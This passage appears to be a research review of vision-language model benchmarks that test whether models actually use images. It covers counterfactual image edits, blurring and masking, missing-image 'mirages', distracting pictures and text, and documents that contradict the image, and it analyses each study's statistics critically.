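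Programs produced 515 of the pairs from 13 templates. Each program keeps a list of the objects, positions and labels in a scene, draws the image from the list and calculates the answer. To make the second image, it changes one entry, redraws the scene and recalculates the answer. The new answer is therefore certain to be correct, and the rest of the picture stays the same.

The other 172 pairs start from images in MathVision, a collection of illustrated mathematics problems. The researchers first replaced each image with noise and dropped the problem if this barely changed a model's probabilities for the answer options, since such a problem can probably be answered from its text. A model then listed the relevant objects, people corrected the list where necessary, and the model planned the smallest edit that would change the answer. An image generator made the edit, and people checked every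 pair for mistakes.

Zhu and colleagues report pair accuracy and a measure of failures to update that they call the *Collapse Rate*:

CR = (pairs with at least one correct answer and the same answer to both images) / (pairs with at least one correct answer).

The formula leaves out pairs where the model is wrong both times, because a repeated wrong answer may only mean that the problem is too hard. It also counts a pair the same way whether the model is right only about the original image or only about the edited one.

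The researchers tested 24 models in May 2026, showing them each image separately. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest pair accuracy, 81.2%, with a Collapse Rate of 7.3%. On the same measures, Claude Opus 4.7 had 57.2% and 13.1%, Grok 4.3 had 52.5% and 18.4%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, had 9.2% and 53.0%. Five versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that other researchers had trained to use image tools, such as zooming in, did little better. All the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, and most ran at low reasoning effort, so the strongest ones might do better if allowed to reason more.

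### Why pair accuracy and collapse diverge

A model can have a low Collapse Rate and still get most pairs wrong. The published percentages make it possible to work out roughly what happened in the 687 pairs for three of the models:

| | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair accuracy | 78.6% | 41.6% | 23.3% |
| Collapse Rate | 5.8% | 2.9% | 50.6% |
| Both images right | 540 | 286 | 160 |
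| One right, same answer to both | 36 | 14 | 245 |
| One right, other answer different or missing | 44 | 167 | 79 |
| Neither right | 67 | 220 | 203 |

Kimi K2.6 and GPT-4o got at least one image right in a similar number of pairs, 467 and 484. When they got only one right, GPT-4o usually gave the same answer to the other image, while Kimi almost never did. Kimi's answers changed with the image, but often to a wrong answer, like the responder that changed its answer from 25 to 40 when Mark planted 30 trees. Kimi's Collapse Rate is half that of GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 is far more sensitive because it gets both images right nearly twice as often.

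Kimi's low rate may also be partly an artifact of the scoring. If a response hit the length limit before the model answered, the scoring program counted it as wrong but not as a repeat. Zhu and colleagues note that this lowers the Collapse Rate of models whose responses are often cut off. The percentages don't show how many of Kimi's 167 other responses gave no answer rather than a wrong one.

An unstable model can have a low Collapse Rate too, because a model that answers at random seldom repeats itself. To check for this, the researchers also made edits of the same size to parts of the image irrelevant to the answer, and tested five models on both kinds of edit. Qwen3.6-Plus changed its answer after 96% of the decisive edits and 2% of the irrelevant ones. GPT-5-mini did so after 81% and 40%, so many of its changes may have had little to do with the decisive detail.

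Collapse was most common when the edit was small, and it fell as the researchers changed more of the objects that mattered. It also varied by more than 30 percentage points between types of task, with the most collapse in tracing paths and connections and the least in arithmetic. Some of the failures may therefore be errors in perceiving the image. The benchmark can't distinguish a model that counts but overlooks the thirteenth tree from one that never counted, because both give the same answer.

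### Showing both images in one conversation

People often show a model an image, get an answer and then show it an updated version. To imitate this, Zhu and colleagues asked ten of the models about the original image and then, in the same conversation, asked the same question about the edited one. Pair accuracy fell from 80.2% to 49.3% for Qwen3.6-Plus and from 81.2% to 69.1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. It barely changed for Gemini 3.1 Pro (77.1% to 76.6%) and rose for GPT-4o (23.3% to 31.0%).

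An earlier answer can apparently make a model either more or less likely to give that answer again. Some models may stay consistent with what they have already said, while others may take a repeated question as a hint that something has changed. Consistent with this, Qwen3.6-Plus repeated its first answer at a rate of 39.2%, compared with 13.2% for GPT-4o. These rates are not directly comparable with the models' Collapse Rates when they saw the images separately (6.8% and 50.6%, respectively), because the denominators differ.

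The sequential test also seems to have limited responses to 1,024 tokens (word pieces), compared with 4,096 in the main test. Responses cut off at the limit could explain some of the loss in accuracy, but not the repeated answers.

### Training with masked images

In an experiment they describe as exploratory, Zhu and colleagues also tried to reduce collapse by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 10,000 examples in which a box marked the relevant region. The model attempted each problem eight times and received a reward for correct answers. It also received a small bonus or penalty based on how much its output probabilities shifted when noise partly covered the marked region. Larger shifts increased the reward, but never enough for a wrong answer to outrank a correct one.

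| Average over the four kinds of edit | Pair accuracy | Collapse Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.5% | 48.8% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 12.2% | 44.1% |
| With the masking bonus | 13.7% | 42.6% |

The averages give each kind of edit equal weight, so the first row differs from the model's overall results. Ordinary training accounts for about three-quarters of the drop in collapse, and the masking bonus adds another 1.5 points to that drop. With one training run of one small model, a difference of that size could be due to chance. The bonus also rewards any shift in the probabilities, even one that wouldn't help the model find a new correct answer.

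### Images that contradict prior knowledge

In a diagram of shapes, neither answer is usually more familiar than the other, but an image of a bird with three wings conflicts with what a model has learned about birds, which normally have two. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of conflict in *Seeing What Is Actually There* with PriVE-Bench, which has 722 ordinary images and 1,469 edited ones that break an expectation. The edits remove parts of objects, change how many parts there are, rearrange fashion logos, or alter common objects. In brain scans, they replace the tumor region with the same region from a different type of MRI scan, and the model has to detect the mismatch.

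The researchers scored each response as correct, as *biased* if it gave the usual answer despite the image, or as other. This shows what accuracy alone can't, namely whether a model that got an edited image wrong had fallen back on the familiar answer. They tested eight models:

| Model | Correct, ordinary images | Correct, edited images | Usual answer, edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% | 51.3% |
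| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 83.7% | 40.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.9% | 39.7% | 53.9% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 73.1% | 37.5% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.3% | 31.6% | 66.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 30.5% | 61.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.8% | 27.5% | 68.6% |

Nearly all the errors on edited images were the usual answer. Counting was the hardest area, with the models giving the usual number 77.9% of the time on average. However, the prompts stated the usual fact before asking the question, for example that birds have two wings before asking for a count of the wings. This makes the benchmark a stress test that pushes models toward the usual answer more than ordinary use does. Some edited images may also be imperfect, and *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports signs that image generators tend to produce familiar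 features when asked for unfamiliar ones.

Poor visual perception does not explain all of the failures. Cropping the image to the relevant part raised GPT-5's accuracy by 4.5 points, and adding a magnified view raised Claude Sonnet 4's by 11.8, but neither change made a real difference on average across all eight models. Showing the ordinary and edited images together worked better, raising accuracy for seven of the eight.

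These averages don't track individual pairs of images, but *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does, for a small Qwen model. The paper used 197 pairs of normal and edited images, in which the edit changed a familiar count, such as the number of an animal's legs. The model answered correctly for 138 of the normal images and 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of the 138 pairs where it got the normal image right, it gave the same answer for the edited image. Telling it to count the legs, instead of asking how many there were, made little difference.

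The strongest models in these two studies date from 2025. Sun and colleagues meant to include Gemini 3.1 Pro but didn't have enough access to finish the tests, and nobody seems to have published PriVE-Bench scores for newer models. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence in *Science Edge Evaluation*. They gave 28 models 1,116 questions about laboratory images such as spectra and microscope pictures. They attributed 22.9% of Gemini 4 Argon's errors and 22.2% of GPT-6 Astra's mainly to prior knowledge overriding what the image showed. Each model made such errors on about one question in ten. Language models first classified the errors from the text of the responses, and experts then reviewed the results. The figures show that the tendency persists, but not how these models would do on PriVE-Bench, because the images weren't edited to contradict expectations.

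### Blurring the decisive region

Degrading an image is easier than editing it, because the tester doesn't have to invent a new scene. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, turned this into a measure called the *Visual Sensitivity Index*. A program takes the main noun in the question, such as "spoon", finds the spoon in the image and blurs that region. The index is the distance between the model's probabilities for the next token before and after the blur:

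VSI = Σ p(a) ln[p(a) / p′(a)],

where p(a) is the probability of token *a* with the clear image and p′(a) is its probability with the blurred one. This distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if nothing changes and has no upper limit.

Zhang measured the index for six open models on three benchmarks of visual perception. It was below 0.05 for 40 to 97% of the questions, depending on the model and benchmark. The models did make some use of the images. In a check with Qwen3-VL-8B, blurring only the relevant region gave an index below 0.05 for about 42% of questions, but blurring the whole image did so for only 6%.

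A large shift in probability is not the same as a correct update. Take a model that has to answer yes or no:

| Probability of "yes", clear image | Probability of "yes", blurred image | VSI | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 0.03 | no |
| 90% | 60% | 0.23 | no |
| 52% | 45% | 0.01 | yes |

The second model has by far the highest index but gives the same answer as before, while the third changes its answer with an index close to zero. Even when a large shift changes the answer, the new answer may be wrong.

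A low index is also hard to interpret, because blurring doesn't make a different answer correct. If the spoon is still recognizable, or the knife and fork beside it make a spoon likely, a model has good reason to keep saying yes. So the index had no consistent relation to errors. On a benchmark about whether objects are present, Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5% of answers wrong in the fifth of questions with the lowest index and none in the fifth with the highest. On a benchmark about basic visual features, the relation reversed, with 15% wrong in the lowest fifth and 25% in the highest.

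Zhang also looked for where the information gets lost. The part of each model that processes images turns them into numbers for the language part to use. On 83 questions with a low index, a simple classifier used those numbers to tell whether the image was blurred, with 72 to 79% accuracy. Blurring changed the models' most probable token on only 2 to 11% of the same questions, so information about the blur survived image processing but seldom changed the answer. This contrast is less striking than it looks, because a model can detect that a spoon is blurred and still have no reason to deny that it is there, and because Zhang chose the questions for their low index in one of the six models.

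### Hiding and replacing the object

Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, blacked out large parts of images. They tested seven open models on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in a picture. The models scored 94 to 98% with the full image and 50 to 57% with no image, where guessing would give about 50%. With three-quarters of the image blacked out, they still scored 76 to 81%. They were clearly using the images, but they could often infer the answer from the part of the scene that was still visible, such as a baseball field where a baseball glove was likely.

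The researchers then took pictures that contained the object and covered either only its pixels or a whole rectangle around it. Qwen3-VL-32B said the object was there in 96% of cases before any covering, 90% with only the pixels covered, and 74% with the rectangle covered. Covering only the pixels leaves a black shape with the object's outline, which may explain part of the difference. Across the models, the probability of "yes" fell relative to "no" even where the answer stayed the same, an effect that measuring accuracy alone would have missed.

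Whether "yes" is wrong when the object is hidden is debatable, but it is clearly wrong when the object has been replaced. Lan and colleagues used an image generator to replace the object with something unrelated, so that the correct answer became "no". The six models they tested this way still answered "yes" in 27 to 63% of cases, with the lowest rate for Qwen3-VL-4B and the highest for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model.

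A tester who degrades an image should also let the model say that it can't tell. In one test that added "unknown" as an option and mixed 75% noise into the images, Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" 81% of the time and Gemma 3 12B 78%. Most other models almost never chose it. With no image at all, even Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma 3 12B never chose "unknown".

### Removing the image

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture was visible in an X-ray, without supplying the images. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, each described details of the missing image without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. With the additional instructions that testers commonly use, most did so 90 to 100% of the time. The researchers call this behavior a *mirage*. Miah (2026), in *Detect Before You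 Leap*, later used a broader test and found mirage rates of 57.3 to 75.0% in 14 models.

Mirages can be dangerous when an upload fails. The researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose missing medical images. It often gave a normal result or no diagnosis, but overall it more often diagnosed diseases, including some that would need urgent treatment, such as heart attacks and skin cancer.

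Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six established benchmarks with and without the images. Without them, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average. Some of that accuracy comes from guessing. One of the six benchmarks consists of yes/no questions about medical scans, so a model that scores 75% on it with the images would keep two-thirds of that score by guessing at random.

Results also vary widely around the average. According to counts elsewhere in the paper, Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of 1,042 microscopy questions (32%) correctly without the images, less than half its 68.8% accuracy with them. This doesn't fit the paper's statement that a model's accuracy without the images exceeded what the images added in every case.

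The researchers trained a text-only Qwen 2.5 model with three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on ReXVQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They used the benchmark's roughly 573,000 public training questions with the images removed. On test questions it had not seen, the model beat all the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

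The model couldn't see the X-rays, so it must have learned patterns in how the questions and answer options were written. The radiologists had not been trained on those patterns. The result is strong evidence that a high score on ReXVQA doesn't require looking at X-rays, much as Gururangan and colleagues showed with their classifier that a high score on SNLI didn't require reading the premise.

### Does a model that can answer without the image ignore it?

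These results don't show that models hardly use images. Imagine 100 questions, 75 of which can be answered from the text alone. One model uses every image it receives and another ignores them all. Without the images, both score 75. That score depends on the questions and on what a model can do with text, so it doesn't show how the model uses an image when it has one. Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images.

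The two models differ in their scores *with* images, because only the one that looks can get the other 25 questions right other than by luck. A fall in accuracy when the image is removed is therefore evidence that the model was using it. An unchanged score isn't evidence that the model was ignoring the image, because both models correctly answer the 75 questions that the text gives away, with or without it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that a tester can't see from a model's output alone that it has ignored an image, and has to infer this by comparing answers with and without the image. That comparison is uninformative when the text and image point to the same answer, so the tester has to make them disagree, as VisualFLIP and PriVE-Bench do.

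There is still reason to suspect that models learn to neglect images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), which also trains models to refuse when the image is missing, explains why. Standard training penalizes a model more when it assigns a lower probability to the correct answer. A model that makes the best possible use of the text alone receives a larger penalty than one that also uses the image, but only by as much as the image helps to predict the answer once the question is known. If the questions in the training data mostly give away their answers, ignoring the images adds almost nothing to the penalty. Models could therefore learn to neglect images, but this argument doesn't prove that they do.

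Tests of the newest models suggest that they do use images. When Han and colleagues removed the images from their laboratory questions, accuracy fell for all 28 models, by 14.5 points on average. These are five of them:

| Model | Accuracy with images | Accuracy without | Withheld an answer because the image was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9% | 31.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
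| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 44.2% | 24.5% | 8.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0% | 12.8% | 51.2% |
| Intern-S1 Pro | 16.3% | 15.6% | 0.5% |

The fall in accuracy when images are removed reflects both how much a model depends on the image and how often it declines to answer because the image is missing, so a tester should report the two separately. GPT-6 Astra lost 34 points and Gemini 4 Argon lost 23, but this does not by itself show that GPT-6 Astra depends more on the images. It declined to answer nearly half the questions because the image was missing, which was the right response, but the scoring counted it as an error. On the questions it did answer, it was right about 38% of the time, compared with 32% for Gemini. Intern-S1 Pro, a model specialized for science, lost almost nothing, but its original score was so low that the images may have been too hard for it.

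### Finding questions that need their images

A no-image baseline is most useful for judging a benchmark. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image on 46.1% of the questions, and adding the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 points across ten subject areas. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found similar variation within one benchmark, where removing the images hardly changed scores on some tasks and lowered them by up to 60 points on others. Gemma 4 31B scored 100% without the images on one multiple-choice task with a fixed layout. Many of the scores that hardly dropped came from a model giving the same answer every time, which happened to be a common correct answer.

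The wording of the no-image baseline also affects the score. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 without images in two ways. They either asked the question as though the image were there, or told the model that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. It usually did worse when told to guess. They suggest that it uses more of a benchmark's hidden patterns when it behaves as if it had an image. The instruction to guess may also make it more cautious. Either way, a tester who looks for flawed questions only by asking models to guess will miss some of them.

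Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning up existing benchmarks by removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this removed about three-quarters of the questions from each of three benchmarks. But some of those questions probably did need the image. A model that picks at random from five options is right 20% of the time, so if three models guessed independently, this method would remove 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions even if every one needed its image.

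The filter also distorts scores on the remaining questions. It keeps only questions that every model answered incorrectly from the text alone, so a model that gives the same answer after seeing the image is certain to be wrong. On the remaining microscopy questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, below the score expected from random guessing. It could often have kept its text-based answer, or the remaining questions could have unusually tempting wrong options. The filtered scores can therefore rank the models used in the filtering, but they don't measure how well any of them interprets images.

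Writing new questions avoids this problem. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) presents a benchmark on which open models answered 40 to 69% of the basic questions correctly with the image and 5 to 9% without it. A high score on this benchmark requires the image, but not necessarily the detail that should decide the answer. A model could still get a question right from the background, as the models in POPE did when most of the picture was black.

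## Irrelevant images, objects and wording around a visual question

Robustness tests for models that take images change parts of the input that shouldn't affect the answer. If a model is asked how many trees Mark has and a photograph shows 12, it should still answer 12 after someone shifts the picture by a few pixels, puts a wheelbarrow beside the trees, attaches a second photograph of a beach, or makes the question multiple-choice. Text that contradicts the picture is a harder case, because a caption that mentions "Mark's 13 trees" is directly relevant to the question and the model has some reason to consider it.

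### Shifts, padding and rotation

Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, made 27 versions of each image in several benchmarks. They shifted the image sideways by up to 16 pixels, padded or cropped its edges by similar amounts, shrank it by a tenth, rotated it by 30 degrees either way, or wrote a short red text near the middle. For one picture of butterflies, a shift of two pixels changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer from "yes" to "no".

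The table gives two results for each kind of edit on NaturalBench, a set of simple questions about photographs. The first is the share of edited versions that changed the model's answer. The second is the share of images with at least one edited version that changed the answer. GPT-4o was tested on only the first 560 images.

| Edit | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, versions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, images | GPT-4o, versions | GPT-4o, images |
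|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift | 6% | 17% | 8% | 19% |
| Padding or cropping | 7% | 17% | 8% | 18% |
| Rotation | 8% | 17% | 8% | 15% |
| Red text | 9% | 25% | 34% | 92% |
| All 27 versions | 7% | 36% | 14% | 93% |

If each version had an independent 7% chance of changing Qwen's answer, 86% of the images would have been affected, but only 36% were. The changes are therefore concentrated in a minority of images, probably those where the model's confidence was already low. Consistent with this, Qwen was right about 88% of the images for which its answer never changed, compared with 79% of all images.

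Some of the red text gives an instruction, such as "Answer 'No'", so it is not irrelevant in the way that a shift is. When the correct answer was "yes", "Answer 'No'" lowered average accuracy from 73% to 52%, while "Answer 'Yes'" raised it to 81%. Neither instruction had much effect on questions with the options A and B.

Rotation can change the correct answer to some questions, such as "Is the squirrel climbing up?" Rosenfeld and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to separate these from questions that don't depend on orientation. Rotating the image still changed responses to the second group for a considerable share of images. For Qwen, rotation affected 26% of the images in a benchmark of scanned documents and 14% in a more general one, presumably because tilted text is harder to read. Rotation was also the most disruptive edit in *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), where a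 model with eight billion parameters was no steadier than one with two billion under several of the edits. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) offers 49 types of distortion, including noise, blur and weather.

Newer models still have the problem. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), making the pictures in physics questions slightly lighter or darker changed 9.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 21.7% of Claude Opus 4.8's, although both models got more than 91% of the original questions right. Claude's rate is surprisingly high, because a model that is right 91.8% of the time with both the original and edited pictures can change at most about 16% of its answers. Either Claude did worse on the edited pictures, or the rate counts a question if any of several edits changed the answer. The study's benchmark does search several variants of an image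 for one that changes the answer, which would produce a higher rate than a single edit.

Jung and colleagues also examined cases where an edit changed the answer of one of two open models. They identified every point where the model's choice of next token differed from its choice with the original image. At 93% of these points, the two most likely next tokens had probabilities less than 0.3 apart, compared with 12% of other points. The edit often changed a close choice between words, and a different word early on led to a different conclusion. Random sampling can change the same close choices without any edit.

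### Objects and backgrounds that suggest the wrong answer

People often carry umbrellas in the rain, so a model may answer "rainy" when a picture shows someone holding an umbrella in bright sunshine. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected 124 patterns of this kind. They started from a model's mistakes, which spared them from guessing in advance which features might mislead it:

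1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from four benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o then picked out 1,717 errors that a spurious feature might explain and named the suspected feature. Human annotators accepted 194 of them.
3. For each one, GPT-4o described two scenes with the same correct answer, one with the suspected feature and one without. An image generator drew ten pictures of each scene, and people checked them.
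4. The researchers kept a pattern if the feature lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points for at least one of three models.

The last step tests robustness, but each set has only ten pictures, so a 30-point gap is a difference of three pictures. A model with a true accuracy of 70% on both sets would show such a gap by chance about 11% of the time, and at least one of three independent models would do so about 29% of the time. Chance alone can't explain why 64% of the candidates passed, but some may have passed by chance. Other patterns, such as mistaking a mannequin for a person, look more like ordinary errors of perception than reliance on spurious features.

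For each pattern, the finished benchmark, SpuriVerse, contains the original image and the ten generated pictures with the misleading feature. On the originals, the best of the 15 models tested scored 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. GPT-4o had already failed all of these questions, and models tend to share mistakes, so the low scores are less surprising. On the generated pictures, scores ranged from 23% to 51%, compared with 64% to 85% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. Part of that gap may come from differences in difficulty, since the ordinary questions are about other things.

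Warning GPT-4o about spurious features raised its score on the originals from 16% to 42%. Training had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained two open models on some of the patterns and tested them on original images from the others, about 25 at a time:

| Training material | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, new patterns | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary questions | Llama 3.2 11B, new patterns | Llama 3.2 11B, ordinary questions |
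|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 79.8% | 48.8% | 71.2% |
| Generated misleading pictures | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Both | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

The researchers suggest that the models learned to avoid shortcuts in general, and that shortcuts had contributed to their accuracy on ordinary questions. But the models may instead have learned to reject whatever answer seemed most obvious, since every generated training picture contained something that suggested a wrong answer. This would also explain the results, because such a rule would help with new misleading pictures and hurt on ordinary questions. Also training the models on the matching pictures without the misleading feature would make the rule useless, because the obvious answer to those is usually right.

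### Extra pictures and extra sentences

Irrelevant material can also come from outside the scene, as a second picture or an added sentence. Liu, Chen and colleagues compared the two in *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?* Their benchmark, I-ScienceQA, has 8,100 items based on school science questions, some with pictures and some without. An image generator produced the distracting pictures, which include landscapes, abstract art and everyday objects. GPT-3.5 wrote the distracting text. In one item, the statement that the Earth is flat comes before a question about whether an object is scratchy or shiny.

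The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The averages cover the 15 models with results in all four conditions.

| Addition | Average | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A picture, for a question without one | −1.5 | −0.5 | −2.3 |
| A second picture beside the original | −0.3 | −2.1 | +6.6 |
| A text hint, for a question without one | −5.1 | −2.0 | −7.0 |
| Extra text in an existing hint | −2.5 | −2.0 | −3.1 |

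Liu and colleagues conclude that text is generally more distracting than images, but many of the pictures had nothing to do with the question, whereas some of the text was deliberately misleading. In a separate analysis of the model VL-Rethinker, contradictory and misleading hints each lowered accuracy by about 3 points, irrelevant hints lowered it by 1.3 points, and complete non sequiturs had no effect, though the totals in this analysis don't match the main results. The greater distraction from text may therefore be due more to misleading content than to text as such.

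The order also reversed for some models on RealWorldQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs. Qwen2-VL's score fell from 67.2% to 62.1% with extra text and to 57.0% with an extra image. LLaVA's fell from 56.5% to 54.4% and 47.8%, respectively. This may be because distractors do more harm when they are in the same form as the evidence. Many science questions can be answered from the text, while RealWorldQA depends on the photograph, and a second photograph can distract from it.

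Accuracy can also change for reasons unrelated to distraction. Three models gained more than six points when a second, irrelevant picture was added, though the picture is unlikely to have helped them with the science. The original and distracted versions may have differed in another way, such as format. An instruction to ignore irrelevant information also raised the smallest Qwen2-VL model from 63.3% to 73.8% on questions with an added picture. The picture had not lowered its accuracy, so the gain can't have come from resisting the distraction. A tester needs to give the same instruction with the unedited questions too.

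### Open, yes/no and multiple-choice questions

A tester can also ask about the same fact in different forms, without adding any extra material. "What color is the chair?" requires the model to name a color, while "Is the chair red?" requires only a yes or no. In *Tinted Frames*, Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked several open models questions in the open form and kept those the models answered correctly. They then asked the same questions in yes/no form, written by GPT-5.1, and as multiple choice. They counted a model as inconsistent on a question if it got either new form wrong.

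Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.1V were inconsistent on more than 15% of questions from GQA, a general benchmark. On another benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate of inconsistency varied by type of task and reached 38%. Questions about counting and spatial relations had some of the highest rates.

These rates show that models often get a question wrong in one form even when they answer it correctly in another, with the same picture and the same fact in question. Each rate counts a failure on either of two new forms, so a model with an independent 8% error rate on each would be inconsistent on about 15% of questions. The rates also leave out questions that a model got wrong in the open form but right in another, so they don't show that the open form is best overall.

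Fan and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input contributes to the model's next token. They estimated that on GQA questions, 19% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention went to the object being asked about in the open form, 12% in the yes/no form and 13% in the multiple-choice form. To test whether this difference affected accuracy, they shifted attention within the image toward the object until its share matched that in the open form. Accuracy rose by about 1.3 points on GQA and by 2.0 to 2.9 points on V*, a benchmark about fine details in high-resolution images.

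The experiment shows that attention affects the answers, but such small gains are weak evidence that it is the main cause. The researchers also directed attention using the object's known location, which amounts to telling the model where to look. That might have helped with open questions as well.

### Text that contradicts the image

An irrelevant sentence should have no effect on the answer, but a sentence that contradicts the picture may be evidence about it. Tests of distraction often mix the two, as I-ScienceQA does. *ENTRAP-VL* (Goyal, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) separates them in a dataset of 800 images, each with a question and eight kinds of accompanying text. One image shows a doormat that reads "welcome". The statement that Jupiter is the largest planet is true but irrelevant to the image. The statement that mats reduce people's weight is false of every mat. The statement that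 the mat reads "departure" contradicts the picture but could be true of another mat.

In another 700 items, the question can be answered from general knowledge and the picture is the possible distraction. For example, a description of an elephant comes with a picture of an elephant, a rhinoceros or a truck. The dataset was deliberately released without results for any model, leaving that testing to others. Testers who use it should separate statements that contradict the correct answer from those that contradict only an irrelevant detail. The statement about the mat contradicts the correct answer to "What does the mat say?", while a false statement about the color of a dog's fur is irrelevant when the question is what the dog is doing.

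As with the user who thinks Mark will have 27 trees, the proper influence of contradictory text depends on how reliable it is and how certain the other evidence is. Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, turn this into a measurement. They compare models with an *ideal observer*, which combines independent pieces of evidence according to Bayes' rule. Let *a* be the answer the image shows and *b* the answer the document gives. The log-odds in favor of the document are LO = log[P(b)/P(a)]. For an ideal observer,

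LO(I,T) − LO(∅) = [LO(I) − LO(∅)] + [LO(T) − LO(∅)].

Here LO(I,T) comes from giving the model both the image and the text, LO(I) from the image alone, LO(T) from the text with a blank grey image, and LO(∅) from a blank image with no text. Subtracting LO(∅) removes any preference the model has without the evidence.

Suppose a picture shows a blue bus, a document describes the bus as red, and the model starts with even odds between the two colors. The picture alone would lead it to odds of 19 to 1 for blue, and the document alone to odds of 9 to 1 for red. Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds, so the combined odds are 19 to 9 for blue and the model should answer "blue". If the picture is so blurred that it supports blue by only 3 to 2, the combined odds are 6 to 1 for red and the model should answer "red". Following the false document is therefore a mistake when the picture is clear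 but correct reasoning when it is this blurred.

To see how real models differ from an ideal observer, Basavaraj and Chandel multiply the image term by a weight w_I and the text term by a weight w_T, and find the weights that best fit the model's behavior. An ideal observer has a weight of 1 for both. They tested four open models on 2,000 questions about objects, colors and positions in photographs. The true documents were mostly photo captions that mention the correct answer, and the false ones replaced that answer with a similar one.

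| Model | Image weight | Text weight | Text weight ÷ image weight | Accuracy with true document | Correct answers abandoned for the false document's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 92.7% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 94.2% | 47.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1.23 | 93.9% | 62.3% |
| LLaVA-0.5B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 92.5% | 71.4% |

The two LLaVA models gave text too much weight relative to the image, and InternVL3 gave it too little. Qwen2-VL was nearly balanced but still abandoned almost half of its correct answers when the document was false. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy on 500 of the questions fell from 96.8% with true documents to 60.2% with false ones. How it weighted text relative to the image is unknown because its interface doesn't provide probabilities.

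Basavaraj and Chandel overstate their case when they describe the abandoned answers as not grounded in the image. Their results imply that the four open models would have gotten 68 to 75% of the questions right from the image alone, about 20 to 25 points less than with a true document. So on many questions the document supplied something the model couldn't see for itself, and relying on it was sensible. Even where the model could see the answer, a confident statement to the contrary might outweigh what it saw.

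The weights show only whether a model combines its two sources consistently, not whether it relies on each one as much as it should. A model whose answers always followed the document could still match the ideal observer perfectly, because the comparison takes the model's reliance on the document as given. The ideal sum also explained only 35 to 56% of the variation in the models' responses, so it describes them only roughly.

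Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, added misleading hints to mathematics problems stated entirely in the image. A hint attributed to a Stanford professor changed more answers than one presented as a user's hunch. The model had little reason to follow either, because the study included only problems that it usually solved without a hint, though giving a professor more weight is reasonable in general.

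A second test by Basavaraj and Chandel uses mirrored pairs of conflicts between image and text. For example, one picture shows a blue bus with a document describing it as red, and the other shows a red bus with a document describing it as blue. A model that follows the text gives the document's color both times, and one that follows the image gives the picture's color. A model that answers "red" both times may be biased toward "red", which the researchers call a concept prior. Models gave the same answer both times in 28 to 41% of 816 pairs.

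A test with only one of the two conflicts would have missed this, but a preference for a concept isn't the only explanation. A model that answers "red" both times follows the text in one case and the image in the other, which could also happen if one photograph was clearer. The results imply that LLaVA-1.6 followed the text in about 61% of cases. If it had done so independently in each case, 48% of the pairs would have had the third outcome, but only 41% did. The other three models also had this outcome less often than independence would predict, so these shares alone are not evidence of a concept prior.

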